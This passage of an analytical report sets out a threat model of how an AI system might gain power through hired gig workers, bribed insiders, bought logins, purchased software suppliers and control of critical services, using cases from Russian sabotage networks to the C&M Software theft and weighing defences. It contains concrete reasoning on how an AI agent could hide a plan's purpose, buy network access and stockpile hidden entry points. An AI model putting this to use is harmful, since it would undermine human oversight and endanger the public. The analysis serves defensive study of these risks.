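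Customers labelled as agents or bots asked for physical work in 75 per cent of their listings, compared with 44.7 per cent for customers labelled human. This would be expected if agents hire people for what software can't do. However, nobody had verified the labels, and the 72 listings in the agent group came from only 20 displayed names, so a few busy customers could account for the difference. YeckehZaare treats the link between agents and physical work as a hypothesis.

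RentAHuman now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, up from the 539,000 registered workers it reported in its first fortnight. Its home page does not show how many tasks have been completed. On Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, the founder, Alexander Liteplo, claims 500,000 users and $20,000 of monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of launch, or four cents per user a month. Creating a profile takes a few minutes. At launch, Gizmodo reported one outside estimate that only 13 per cent of people who had signed up had connected a wallet to receive money.

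Many people are willing to do this work, but the number of jobs that customers have paid for is unknown and may be small. For gaining power, the supply of workers matters more. An agent with real money and a real task would have found plenty of applicants, since the median listing in February had 29.

### Dividing a plan into errands

A retailer that wants to open a shop without alerting its rivals might pay one person to count passers-by, another to photograph empty premises and a third to note bus times. Each errand would seem ordinary, and only the retailer would know that a shop was planned. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* warns that a stalker could learn a person's daily routine in the same way, from strangers who each report one harmless fact. People have always been able to divide work like this, but an AI agent could write and track hundreds of errands at once.

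A worker who doesn't know the purpose of a task is safer to hire but less useful. Someone who knew why Rogers's flyers mattered could have printed more or telephoned the organiser, but Rogers could only go home. A customer who hides the purpose must either foresee every such problem or wait for each report, write a new task and find somebody to take it. This may be tolerable for counting passers-by over a month, but it works poorly when the customer has to respond to engineers trying to regain control of a pumping station.

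Some acts also reveal their own purpose. A worker can buy a padlock without wondering why, but would recognize a request to set fire to a warehouse or break into a control room as criminal, however it was worded. Errands work well for gathering information, moving goods and opening accounts, which might help an actor gain access. Disrupting or holding a critical system mostly requires people who know at least that they are committing a crime.

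### The legal position of the worker

Legal responsibility also depends on what people knew. Under what Krook calls the innocent agent principle, a person who gets an unwitting helper to carry out a crime is responsible for it, and the helper generally is not. If an AI agent arranges the crime, the AI cannot have a guilty mind in law because software is not a legal person. The workers may have known nothing about the crime, and the user may have asked for something lawful. Krook calls the result a responsibility gap, in which nobody is legally responsible for the harm.

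The gap is narrow when an identifiable user wanted the crime, because the law can treat the agent as that user's tool. It is wider when the user is anonymous, and wider still when several agents pass the work among themselves before a person receives it. Krook proposes strict liability, meaning liability without proof of intent, for users and workers who take commonly known risks, and further duties for developers. Strict liability seems harsh for workers. Someone paid a few dollars to phone a library can't easily investigate the customer, while the platform can see all of that customer's listings.

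The JURIST article also raises the unsettled question of who owes the wages when the party that posted the job cannot be sued. It might be the agent's developer, the account owner or the platform. Older marketplaces have used their terms to try to avoid being treated as employers. Taskrabbit's *Global Terms of Service* make the client responsible for determining the task and choosing the worker, and Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* classes its workers as independent contractors. Courts can disregard such terms. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that Uber's drivers were entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled their work so closely. An AI agent that specified every movement would control the work even more closely.

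### Recruits for Russian sabotage

The strongest evidence of what an actor can pay strangers to do from a distance comes from Russian intelligence services. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments expelled many Russian diplomats, and the services came to rely on people recruited through messaging apps. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, compares the system to the gig economy. The recruiter offers a task and a price, often pays in cryptocurrency, and may never meet the recruit.

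In October 2025 a Polish court convicted three Ukrainians of taking part in a series of attacks in Poland and the Baltic countries. The same day, a Lithuanian court sentenced a fourth Ukrainian, who had set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius. According to RUSI, the 18-year-old arsonist had been promised €10,000 and received a used car. That month a British court sentenced five men for burning a London warehouse that stored aid for Ukraine.

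Two research organisations, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) and GLOBSEC, keep the fullest dataset on the recruits. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) counts 151 incidents in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026, with 172 known perpetrators. About 95 per cent of the perpetrators had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. Money was the most important motive, though 26 people held clear pro-Kremlin views, and some of these, including the leader of the London arsonists, had offered their services on their own initiative.

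Pay was low for the risk. RUSI, relying largely on what experts told a workshop in Warsaw, reports offers of a few dollars for graffiti, $400 for installing a camera and up to $10,000 for crimes such as murder. Some recruits received nothing. Gloaguen (2026), in *Les opérations « hybrides » russes en Europe*, reports pay of about €100 a day each for men arrested in June 2024 over slogans and coffins painted on walls in Paris. Around half the people in ICCT's dataset had travelled to the target country for the job, and most of them earned a few hundred euros. Recruiters often began with a small, simple task, then raised the pay and the seriousness of the crime.

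No public source gives a reliable success rate. Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe* reports that European security services say they have prevented more attacks than have succeeded, but the services are assessing their own performance. An interviewee in OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* called mass recruitment online "trash fishing" because so few attempts succeed and each costs so little.

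The chance of arrest is just as hard to estimate. ICCT's dataset omits perpetrators who were never identified. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely identified who was behind them, though some may have been accidents or ordinary crime. Suspects who are identified can also avoid arrest. Two men suspected of an explosion on the Warsaw–Lublin railway in November 2025 were identified but escaped to Belarus.

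Recruits often work with others, and some are used more than once, so the common picture of a lone, disposable recruit is partly wrong. ICCT found that roughly 90 per cent acted with at least one other person. Schuurman (2026), in *Mapping Russia’s covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, studied 145 recruits and found that more than a third took part in several operations. Intelligence officers worked through handlers and intermediaries, in a hierarchy whose members knew little about one another. In May 2026 Poland's internal security service reported that Russia was moving from individual recruits to "professional" networks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If that is right, it suggests that even a state could not do everything it wanted with the strangers it could hire most cheaply.

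An AI system could do much of a handler's work, since recruits often know their handler only through messages and payments. Some recruits never knew they were working for Russia. But Russia's services could also call on friends of earlier recruits and on people in occupied Ukraine who knew refugees abroad, and they had territory where saboteurs could hide. An AI system without human allies would lack these advantages.

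The fires, damaged railway track and exploding parcels that Russia paid for caused disruption, and cargo companies and aviation authorities changed their procedures afterwards. But none of the incidents that ICCT and RUSI describe gave Russia control of a critical system.

### What pay does not buy

The principal-agent problem is economists' term for the difficulty of getting someone to act on your behalf when they have other interests and you can't see everything they do. The hirer is the principal and the worker is the agent, so an AI agent that hires a person is the principal in this sense.

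In the simplest form of the problem, the hirer can't see how much work was done. A photograph proves that a worker reached the shop, but not that the worker stayed for three hours and counted every customer. A hirer can demand more proof, as many of RentAHuman's customers do, but some workers will refuse to hand over their identity or location for $10. Checking is harder when the job is a crime. After arson attempts on a Lithuanian manufacturer of military equipment in 2024, the Russian network sent another man to assess the damage, according to ICCT. This gave the network another person to pay, who could also inform on it. Any photograph or video that satisfies the hirer would also be useful evidence for a prosecutor.

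Workers can also take the money and disappear. Escrow reduces this risk for lawful jobs, because the platform can settle a dispute. Courts won't enforce a contract for arson, so the hirer has no legal remedy, and neither does the arsonist who is promised €10,000 and receives an old car instead. Participants in RUSI's workshop wanted governments to publicise cases of recruits being cheated, reasonably believing that people who expect to be cheated will be harder to recruit.

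The greatest danger to a secret plan is that someone informs the police. Suppose that each person who knows about the plan has the same chance $p$ of informing, and that they decide independently. With $n$ such people, the chance that nobody informs is

$$P(\text{nobody informs}) = (1-p)^n$$

The table shows the result for two assumed values of $p$.

| People who know | Nobody informs, if $p$ is 1% | Nobody informs, if $p$ is 5% |
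| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% |

A hirer might accept a 5 per cent risk that one recruit will go to the police. With twenty equally trustworthy recruits, it is more likely than not that at least one will. The value of $p$ surely varies with the crime, since more people would report a plan to cut off a city's water than a plan to paint a wall. It also rises when the hirer recruits in the open. Participants in RUSI's workshop had posed as recruits in several online conversations, and a police officer, for whom $p$ is 100 per cent, can do the same.

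However, people do not decide independently whether to talk. Two friends who take a job together may both keep quiet out of loyalty, or both confess after one is arrested. A hierarchy like the one Schuurman describes limits the damage, because an informer can expose only the people and tasks he knows about. The formula gives the chance that no one talks, but a hirer does not need everyone to keep quiet if the parts of the plan are separate.

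Cheap, unreliable recruits can produce a steady supply of disruption, but a joint operation that depends on every one of them will probably fail. If ten recruits separately attempt an act of vandalism, each with a one-in-five chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 per cent, so at least one succeeds 89 per cent of the time. If a single plan needs all ten people, and each is 80 per cent reliable, it succeeds only 11 per cent of the time.

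The longer a group must keep control, the more chances its recruits have to inform. If ten people must keep a secret for 26 weeks, and each has a 1 per cent chance of informing in any week, the chance that nobody informs is $0.99^{260}$, or about 7 per cent. Higher pay might lower the weekly risk, but it would also make the recruits' spending easier to notice. A hirer would do better to rely on fewer people, perhaps by bribing one employee who already has access or by giving AI workers every job that doesn't require a body.

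## Buying access through insiders, stolen credentials and suppliers

An insider is someone with legitimate access to a system who can be paid, deceived or coerced into misusing it. Within minutes, an employee with a login can give a buyer access that hired outsiders might never get. An actor who can't find a willing insider can buy a stolen login, or buy a supplier whose software the targets already trust. Criminals and intelligence services have done all of these things, sometimes for surprisingly little money.

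### The C&M Software theft

C&M Software connects smaller Brazilian banks and payment companies to the central bank's systems, including Pix, the country's instant payment system. In March 2025 a stranger approached João Nazareno Roque, a junior developer at C&M, in a São Paulo bar. Greig reports in *Brazilian police arrest IT worker over $100 million cyber theft* that Roque told investigators he sold his login. He allegedly received about $2,700 in total, R$5,000 for the login and R$10,000 in May for helping the buyers connect remotely.

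The security firm Apura reconstructed the theft in a report published by LACNIC (2025), the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean. Between 2:03 and 7:04 on the morning of 30 June, the thieves sent 166 Pix transfers from the reserve account of BMP, a company that provides banking services to other financial firms. They took R$541 million, about 36,000 times the alleged bribe. Brazilian authorities later put the total stolen from all the institutions at more than R$813 million ($151 million), according to The Brazilian Report.

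That ratio understates what the theft required, because the bribe bought only the access that the group couldn't get for itself. Apura estimates that at least five people planned the theft for several months, and they knew the Brazilian payment system in detail. They also needed accounts to receive the money. BMP's R$541 million went to 29 companies and 79 individuals, and one company that received R$45 million during the attack had opened 19 days earlier.

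With that piece, the thieves could apparently use the digital keys with which C&M's clients signed their payments. The central bank's system accepted the transfers because it relied on the sending institution to check for fraud beforehand. An employee of another bank raised the alarm at about 4:00, telephoning BMP about R$18 million that had just arrived.

BMP stopped the transfers three hours later, and the central bank disconnected C&M the same day. The disconnection affected Pix at nearly 300 institutions, some of which could not make payments until 3 July, when C&M's service resumed during the daytime on weekdays only. Most of the disruption to the payment system therefore came from the response to the theft. The thieves were using Pix to move the money, so they had good reason to keep it running.

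Police arrested Roque on 3 July, and the authorities froze R$270 million. The Brazilian Report describes a later operation in which police arrested 19 people in Brazil, six in Spain and one in Argentina.

### The Coinbase support agents

At Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, criminals paid cash to overseas support agents, allegedly in India, to copy customer records. The Record's *Nearly 70,000 impacted by Coinbase breach involving $20 million ransom demand* reports that the breach began in December 2024 and affected 69,461 people. The records included passport photographs, bank account numbers and account balances. These details helped the criminals pose convincingly as Coinbase and trick some customers into sending them money.

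In May 2025 the criminals demanded $20 million not to publish the data. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction. Coinbase disclosed the bribes but not their size, so the comparison has to start from the sums linked to the stolen data. The ransom demand was $288 for each affected customer. Coinbase estimated its own costs at $180 million to $400 million (Fortune, 2025), or at least $2,600 per affected customer.

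Some of that cost is reimbursement for money that criminals received. Much of the rest would be repair work, from which they gained nothing. A bribe that brings in little money can therefore be excellent value for an actor that only wants to do damage.

The support agents could read records but couldn't move money. FX News Group's *Coinbase confirms $20M extortion attempt* reports Coinbase's statement that the breach exposed no passwords, private keys or funds. According to BeyondMachines, Coinbase's monitoring had caught staff opening records without a business reason in the months before the ransom demand, and the company had dismissed those staff, but copies of the records had already been taken.

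### The market for logins

An initial access broker breaks into company networks or collects working logins, then sells the access. The buyer is often a ransomware gang, which locks or steals a company's files and demands payment. Brokers advertise on criminal forums, so researchers can see the asking prices but rarely what buyers pay.

Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) gives an average asking price for access of $113,275 across five forums in the second half of 2025. A year earlier, the same security company found an average of $2,726 across three forums. Prices probably did not rise fortyfold. Rapid7 had added DarkForums, where sellers asked for far more than on the other forums, and a few very high asking prices can pull up an average. For example, if 99 sellers ask for $3,000 and one asks for $11 million, the average is about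 $113,000. On RAMP, an invitation-only forum, the average was almost $6,400, and two sellers had posted nearly four-fifths of the listings that Rapid7 analysed.

Other price estimates are lower. Nearly 40 per cent of the offers in Rapid7's 2024 sample cost between $500 and $1,000. Cyberint, another security company, found most listings between $500 and $3,000, with a few above $10,000. The training organisation SANS gives an average of about $671 for 2025. No single average describes this market, but a buyer with a few thousand dollars can choose from many networks.

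Brokers earn little compared with what their customers steal. SANS reports $14 million in traced cryptocurrency payments to brokers, up from about $1 million in 2020. The $14 million is less than a tenth of what the C&M thieves took, though it excludes any untraced payments.

The victim's annual revenue is the main influence on price, according to the security company ZeroFox, because it limits the ransom that a gang can demand. Suppose that a company has revenue $V$, that the gang demands a share $s$ of it and has a chance $p$ of being paid, and that the rest of the attack costs $c$. The most the gang should pay for a login is then

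$$\text{highest price} = p\,s\,V - c$$

Suppose a gang demands 1 per cent of a company's $50 million revenue, with a 2 per cent chance of being paid and other costs of $5,000. Its expected income from the attack is $10,000, so it would pay up to $5,000 for the login. If the company had twice the revenue, the gang would pay up to $15,000.

Privilege, or how much an account is allowed to do, affects $p$ and $c$. An ordinary employee's account may open only a few folders. A domain administrator can change settings on most of a company's computers, which saves the buyer work and improves the chance of finishing before anyone notices. If administrator access doubled the chance of payment to 4 per cent, the highest price would again be $15,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how a modest difference in privilege can produce a large difference in price. Of the offers in Rapid7's latest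 sample that stated a level of privilege, about a third included domain administrator rights.

In practice, asking prices are only loosely related to victims' revenue. On Exploit, one of the older forums, victims' average revenue fell from about $314 million to $58 million while asking prices rose sixfold. Rapid7 also warns that the revenue figures, which brokers look up themselves, may be wrong.

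A login at a small water company could be cheap because the company has little revenue, which would make it a bargain for a buyer interested in the water supply rather than a ransom. However, ZeroFox reports higher bids for critical infrastructure, which would reduce the discount. The login may also give access only to the company's email and invoices, not to its operational technology, the computers that run pumps, valves and circuit breakers.

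An AI agent could use this market more easily than it could approach an insider in a São Paulo bar, because the seller communicates by text and takes cryptocurrency. The price would not be a major obstacle. The most successful of Andon Labs' simulated shopkeepers could cover the C&M bribe with about ten weeks' surplus, if it could earn that surplus from real customers. But a newcomer would need an invitation to join RAMP, and anyone buying on an open forum risks dealing with a fraudster or the police.

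### Buying a supplier

Many websites load small pieces of code from another company's server each time somebody opens a page. Whoever owns the server's address can change that code without the site owners' permission. In 2014, the Financial Times' laboratory built Polyfill.io, a free service of this kind that helped older browsers display newer pages.

In February 2024 the maintainer of polyfill.io sold the address to a company called Funnull for an undisclosed price. cside's *Web Supply Chain Attack Explained* (2026) describes what followed. The service's creator, who had never owned the address, publicly told websites to remove its code that month. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many other companies, also distrusted the unknown buyer and set up a safe copy of the code. By June, polyfill.io was sending some mobile visitors to betting and adult sites. Researchers exposed this on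 24 and 25 June, and the company that had registered the address suspended it on 27 June.

cside puts the number of affected websites above 490,000, and says early reports of 100,000 came from a search tool that stopped counting at that figure. cside sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in a large number, but Censys, a company that scans the internet, independently counted 384,773 affected servers. The US government imposed sanctions on Funnull in May 2025. The US Treasury accuses Funnull of altering the code it had bought and of supplying infrastructure to investment scams that cost American victims more than $200 million (*Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator*).

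The price of a similar purchase is roughly known. In early 2025 a buyer known only as "Kris" paid a six-figure sum for a business that made more than 30 plugins, small programs that add features to websites built with WordPress. InfoQ's *Attacker Bought 30 WordPress Plugins on Flippa and Backdoored All of Them* (2026) puts their combined installations at 400,000, so the buyer paid between 25 cents and $2.50 per installation. In 2017 another buyer paid $15,000 for a plugin with 200,000 installations, or 7.5 cents per installation.

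Kris, who bought the plugins, added a backdoor (a hidden way in) with the first change to the software, according to anchor.host's *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor* (2026). The backdoor gave Kris access to hundreds of thousands of websites. It lay unused from August 2025 until April 2026, when it began to fill websites with spam that only Google's indexing software could see, to try to improve the spam's search rankings. WordPress.org, which distributes the plugins, closed all 31 within two days.

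In 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that made cipher machines, for about $5.75 million. The agencies had the company sell governments around the world machines whose codes they could break. They shared the profits, so the targets in effect paid for the operation. The BND withdrew in the early 1990s and the CIA stayed until 2018. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the full story in 2020.

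Money only partly explains why Crypto AG was so productive. The agencies also had codebreakers, listening stations and the ability to keep a secret for decades, which they didn't get by buying the company. The Soviet Union and China never became customers. Reading a foreign government's messages is a great advantage in a negotiation, but it doesn't let anyone give that government orders.

### Trust without a purchase

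The people behind the XZ Utils backdoor obtained a position like Kris's without any known payment. XZ Utils is a free compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. For years, one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him improvements. Other accounts, perhaps belonging to the same people, complained that Collin was working too slowly and pressed him to share the job. He eventually let Jia Tan publish new versions.

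In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of the compression software XZ Utils with a backdoor that could have let its makers run commands on a vast number of servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it about five weeks later after noticing that remote logins took half a second longer than he expected. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems but very few computers in everyday use.

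The attack took more than two years of skilled and mostly helpful work. That is expensive for a human team, but AI labour might make it much cheaper, since one system could maintain dozens of helpful identities and wait. An actor with no money but plenty of competent labour may therefore gain the same access as one who pays.

### What the defences cost an attacker

Two-person approval prevents an employee from completing a sensitive action until a colleague confirms it. An attacker must then recruit both, and each offer risks a report to the police. Suppose that an employee who receives an offer accepts with probability $a$, reports it with probability $r$, and otherwise refuses and says nothing. Silent refusals change nothing, so an attacker who keeps asking succeeds if an acceptance comes before a report:

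$$P(\text{one insider}) = \frac{a}{a+r} \qquad P(\text{two insiders}) = \left(\frac{a}{a+r}\right)^{2}$$

If 5 per cent of employees would accept a bribe and 20 per cent would report the offer, an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of recruiting one insider before someone reports it, but only a 4 per cent chance of recruiting two. Recruiting two also doubles the amount paid in bribes. Like the earlier formula for informers, this calculation assumes that people decide independently. It also assumes that one report ends the plan.

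The second approval must also happen somewhere the bribed employee can't alter. If the C&M thieves could sign payments with BMP's keys, a second signature inside BMP's own software might not have stopped them. A Brazilian court had a better arrangement. In 2021 fraudsters got into its document system and altered a judge's order so that R$286,272 would go to one of them. *Homem é condenado na Bahia por invadir sistema da Justiça Federal* (Ribeiro, 2026) reports that a clerk checked the order before it went to the bank and noticed that the account number and name had changed.

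Limiting privileges means giving each employee only the access the job requires. Because of such limits at Coinbase, bribed agents could sell customer data but not customers' coins. An attacker then has to recruit someone more senior, recruit several people, or do further work after getting in. Buyers pay brokers more for an administrator's login to avoid that extra work, so the difference in price is a rough measure of it.

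Transaction limits reduce what a successful attacker can take. The average transfer out of BMP's account was R$3.3 million. A limit of R$15,000 per transfer would have forced the thieves to send about 36,000 transfers instead of 166. Software can do that quickly, so a limit on the total leaving an account would be stronger. A limit of R$10 million an hour would have held the thieves to about R$50 million in five hours. Such limits also inconvenience honest customers who need to move large sums at night. Security experts say in Central Banking's *Brazil’s ‘biggest-ever’ heist highlights cyber security gaps* that basic measures at the targeted banks could have prevented the theft.

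Staff vetting offers limited protection because a check before hiring can reveal debts or a criminal record, but not an offer made years later. It can also miss people who work for a contractor, as the Coinbase agents did and as Roque did according to Correio Braziliense's *O maior ataque hacker da história do país* (2025). Encouraging staff to report offers may protect better. In the example above, raising the share who report from 20 to 45 per cent would halve the attacker's chance of finding one insider.

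Changes of software ownership get less attention than staff or payments do. The Next Web's *Someone bought 30 WordPress plugins and planted backdoors in all of them* (2026) says that WordPress.org doesn't review a plugin's code when it changes hands. mySites.guru (2026) points out that there is a transfer process, and that owners of larger plugins must email the plugins team. Even a careful review on the day of the sale would have missed the backdoor, because the buyer added it months later. Stronger login checks wouldn't have helped either, because the buyer owned the account.

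Continuing to review a new owner's changes would force an attacker to hide malicious code better or run an honest business for longer. Website operators can also keep a fixed copy of a supplier's code, which a new owner can't alter. They must then install every security fix themselves, and many operators of small websites never would.

### Why control costs more than access

Published cases are a poor sample of what bribes achieve, so the $2,700 that opened a way into Brazil's payment system doesn't show that a rich actor could buy control of almost anything. Newspapers report the employee who let thieves take R$541 million, but nobody counts those who refused an offer or took the money and disappeared. The sample also leaves out successes that stayed secret. For example, a list of hostile software and equipment suppliers made in 1980 would probably not have included Crypto AG.

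An owner can keep bought access for a long time by doing nothing that anyone notices. The WordPress backdoor survived for eight months while its owner left it alone, but only about two days once it became active. The C&M thieves lost their access within hours of the first large transfer. The Crypto AG operation lasted 48 years because the agencies listened to customers' messages without stopping them from arriving. But controlling a power grid or payment network requires continually giving orders that its engineers and customers will notice.

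A patient actor could avoid this problem by collecting hidden access and using all of it at once. Bribing a hundred insiders at the C&M price would cost about $270,000. If defenders found 5 per cent of the remaining entry points each month, about 66 would be left after eight months. That might be enough for serious disruption, and this is the most worrying use of cheap access. But once the attack began, every victim would start looking for how the attacker got in, and the attacker would have to keep control of dozens of systems while people could disconnect them, as the central bank disconnected C&M.

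Someone who openly buys the company that runs a system faces much less resistance. The company's engineers follow the new owner's orders as part of their jobs, and the police have no reason to intervene.

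## Ownership, service contracts and political spending

Openly buying a critical system costs far more than bribing somebody inside it. Anyone who holds more than half the votes in a company can choose its directors, who choose its managers, though this doesn't always require half the shares. Many technology companies have issued founders' shares that carry ten votes each. If a founder holds all of these, and they make up a fraction $b$ of the company's shares, the founder has a majority when

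$$10b > 1-b, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad b > \tfrac{1}{11}$$

Just over 9 per cent of the shares is therefore enough. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 13 per cent of Meta's shares and about 61 per cent of its votes.

Governments can block some buyers of critical systems. In 2016 the state of New South Wales offered investors 50.4 per cent of a 99-year lease on Ausgrid, which distributes electricity across much of Sydney. The bidders were State Grid, which the Chinese government owns, and Cheung Kong Infrastructure of Hong Kong. Australia screens foreign investment, so the federal treasurer, Scott Morrison, had to decide whether selling to either bidder was in the national interest. He rejected both on security grounds. Two Australian investors, AustralianSuper and IFM Investors, then paid A$16.2 billion for the stake.

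Screening laws have thresholds, and a buyer can stay below them. In 2018 China's State Grid tried to buy 20 per cent of 50Hertz, which runs the high-voltage grid in northern and eastern Germany. The German government could veto foreign purchases only of stakes of 25 per cent or more, so a German state-owned bank bought the stake instead. Germany lowered the threshold for critical infrastructure to 10 per cent that December. Most screening laws also apply only to foreign buyers. Britain's 2021 law covers domestic buyers too, but in many countries a local billionaire or AI company would face only ordinary merger rules.

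The law and the staff's willingness to follow orders still limit an owner's control of a power grid. A regulator caps what Ausgrid may charge, and the company's licence requires it to be able to run the network from inside Australia. Engineers who would follow an order to repair a substation might well refuse one to black out Sydney.

### Starlink in Ukraine

A supplier can have power over a system it doesn't own if its customers can't replace it quickly. Suppose losing a service costs a customer $L$ a day and finding a substitute takes $T$ days. The customer should be willing to make concessions worth up to about $L \times T$ to keep the service. If the loss is \$10 million a day and a substitute takes 300 days, that limit is about \$3 billion. If a second supplier could take over in a week, it would be about \$70 million.

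Starlink, run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, provides internet access through thousands of satellites in low orbit. Ukraine's army came to depend on it soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and no other company could offer an equivalent. Two decisions about coverage that September are still disputed.

The first concerned Crimea. Musk says that Ukraine urgently asked SpaceX to provide coverage as far as Sevastopol, where Russia's fleet was based, and that he refused because SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk originally said that he had switched off existing coverage. Isaacson corrected this after Musk replied that the area had never been covered.

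The second decision is less certain. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three unnamed sources, that Musk had ordered a Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's counteroffensive in the Kherson region. The order covered the area near Beryslav, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. A SpaceX engineer reportedly told colleagues, "We have to do this," according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk Killed Starlink Over Ukraine, Hurting a Counteroffensive Against Russia*. Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022* attributes the order to fear of nuclear escalation and says that Ukrainian troops lost communications and failed to surround the Russian positions. SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate, and Musk had earlier written that he would never turn Starlink off in Ukraine.

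Even by Musk's own account, the head of a private company decided whether an army could carry out an attack. But refusing a service can only stop a customer from doing something, and Musk couldn't direct Ukraine's forces, which recaptured the city of Kherson that November.

Governments responded by signing contracts and planning substitutes. The US defence department signed a contract with SpaceX in 2023 to pay for Starlink in Ukraine, which made the terms less dependent on the company's goodwill. The European Union ordered its own network of about 290 satellites in December 2024, but doesn't expect full service until about 2030. In the formula above, $T$ has been a matter of years. In February 2026, Ukraine still relied on Starlink enough to set up a registration scheme with SpaceX that cut off terminals Russian troops were using.

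### Concentration in cloud computing

Three companies sell most of the world's cloud computing. The table compares figures from Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) with Synergy figures reported in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026).

| Company | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
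| Google | 13% | 16% |
| All three (before rounding, for 2025) | 63% | 61% |

Their combined share fell slightly while the market grew from \$107 billion to \$167.7 billion a quarter. AI developers are among the newcomers. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* reports that SpaceX, which now includes Musk's AI company xAI, has 3 per cent of the market and Anthropic has 2 per cent, so both are in the top ten.

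Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. The three leaders contribute 1,293 points, and the smaller companies would bring the total to a little under 1,400. Under the US merger guidelines of 2023, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, so cloud computing is well below that threshold. However, the measure does not reflect how hard it is for customers to leave a provider. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed provider in a year.

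An accident at Amazon on 20 October 2025 showed some of what depends on the company's computers. Two automated processes in its Northern Virginia region interfered with each other and left a blank entry in the directory that other computers used to find one of its databases. Amazon corrected the entry within about three hours, but services that relied on the database had also failed, and full recovery took about 15 hours. The failure affected Snapchat, Signal, the payment app Venmo and several British banks. A deliberate shutdown could be much worse, because the people who know how to repair the system would be working for the company that had switched it off.

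Buying from several suppliers is the obvious protection, but somebody has to pay for spare capacity that is usually idle. If a government divides its work equally among four companies and one stops, each of the others must take on a third more work. The suppliers must also be independent of one another. Four software companies that all rent computers from Amazon in Virginia offer little protection against a failure there.

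Competition law can block mergers and punish companies that abuse a dominant position, but it generally allows a company to become dominant by offering a better product. It is also slow. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and the court did not rule on remedies until September 2025. If a supplier threatened to cut off a payment network, the threat would succeed or fail long before a case like that reached a ruling on remedies.

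### The US defence department and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government tried to end a supplier's control over how its AI could be used. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not account for the kinds of surveillance AI made possible.

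On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential. Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military.

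Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. On 27 August the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. She found it hard to reconcile a genuine fear of sabotage with the threat to call Anthropic essential or with the department's later message that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered authorised and necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as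 supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The department may therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the ruling doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration opposed this request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

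In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the department's position. He argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses leaves commanders uncertain whether their tools will work. A rule that lets a supplier forbid uses it considers dangerous also lets a worse supplier forbid useful ones, so anyone worried about Musk's power over Ukraine's army has reason to take this argument seriously, whatever they think of Anthropic's two restrictions.

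Anthropic had much less leverage than SpaceX, however. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy by technical means, see how the department used Claude, or access the software once the department had installed it. Hegseth also said he had "many other vendors to choose from". Even so, replacing Claude took time, and the department wanted Anthropic to keep providing it for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports Anthropic's claim that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. A government with good alternatives can evidently do a supplier great harm, but it would be in a far weaker position if one company's models were years ahead of the rest.

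### Emergency powers

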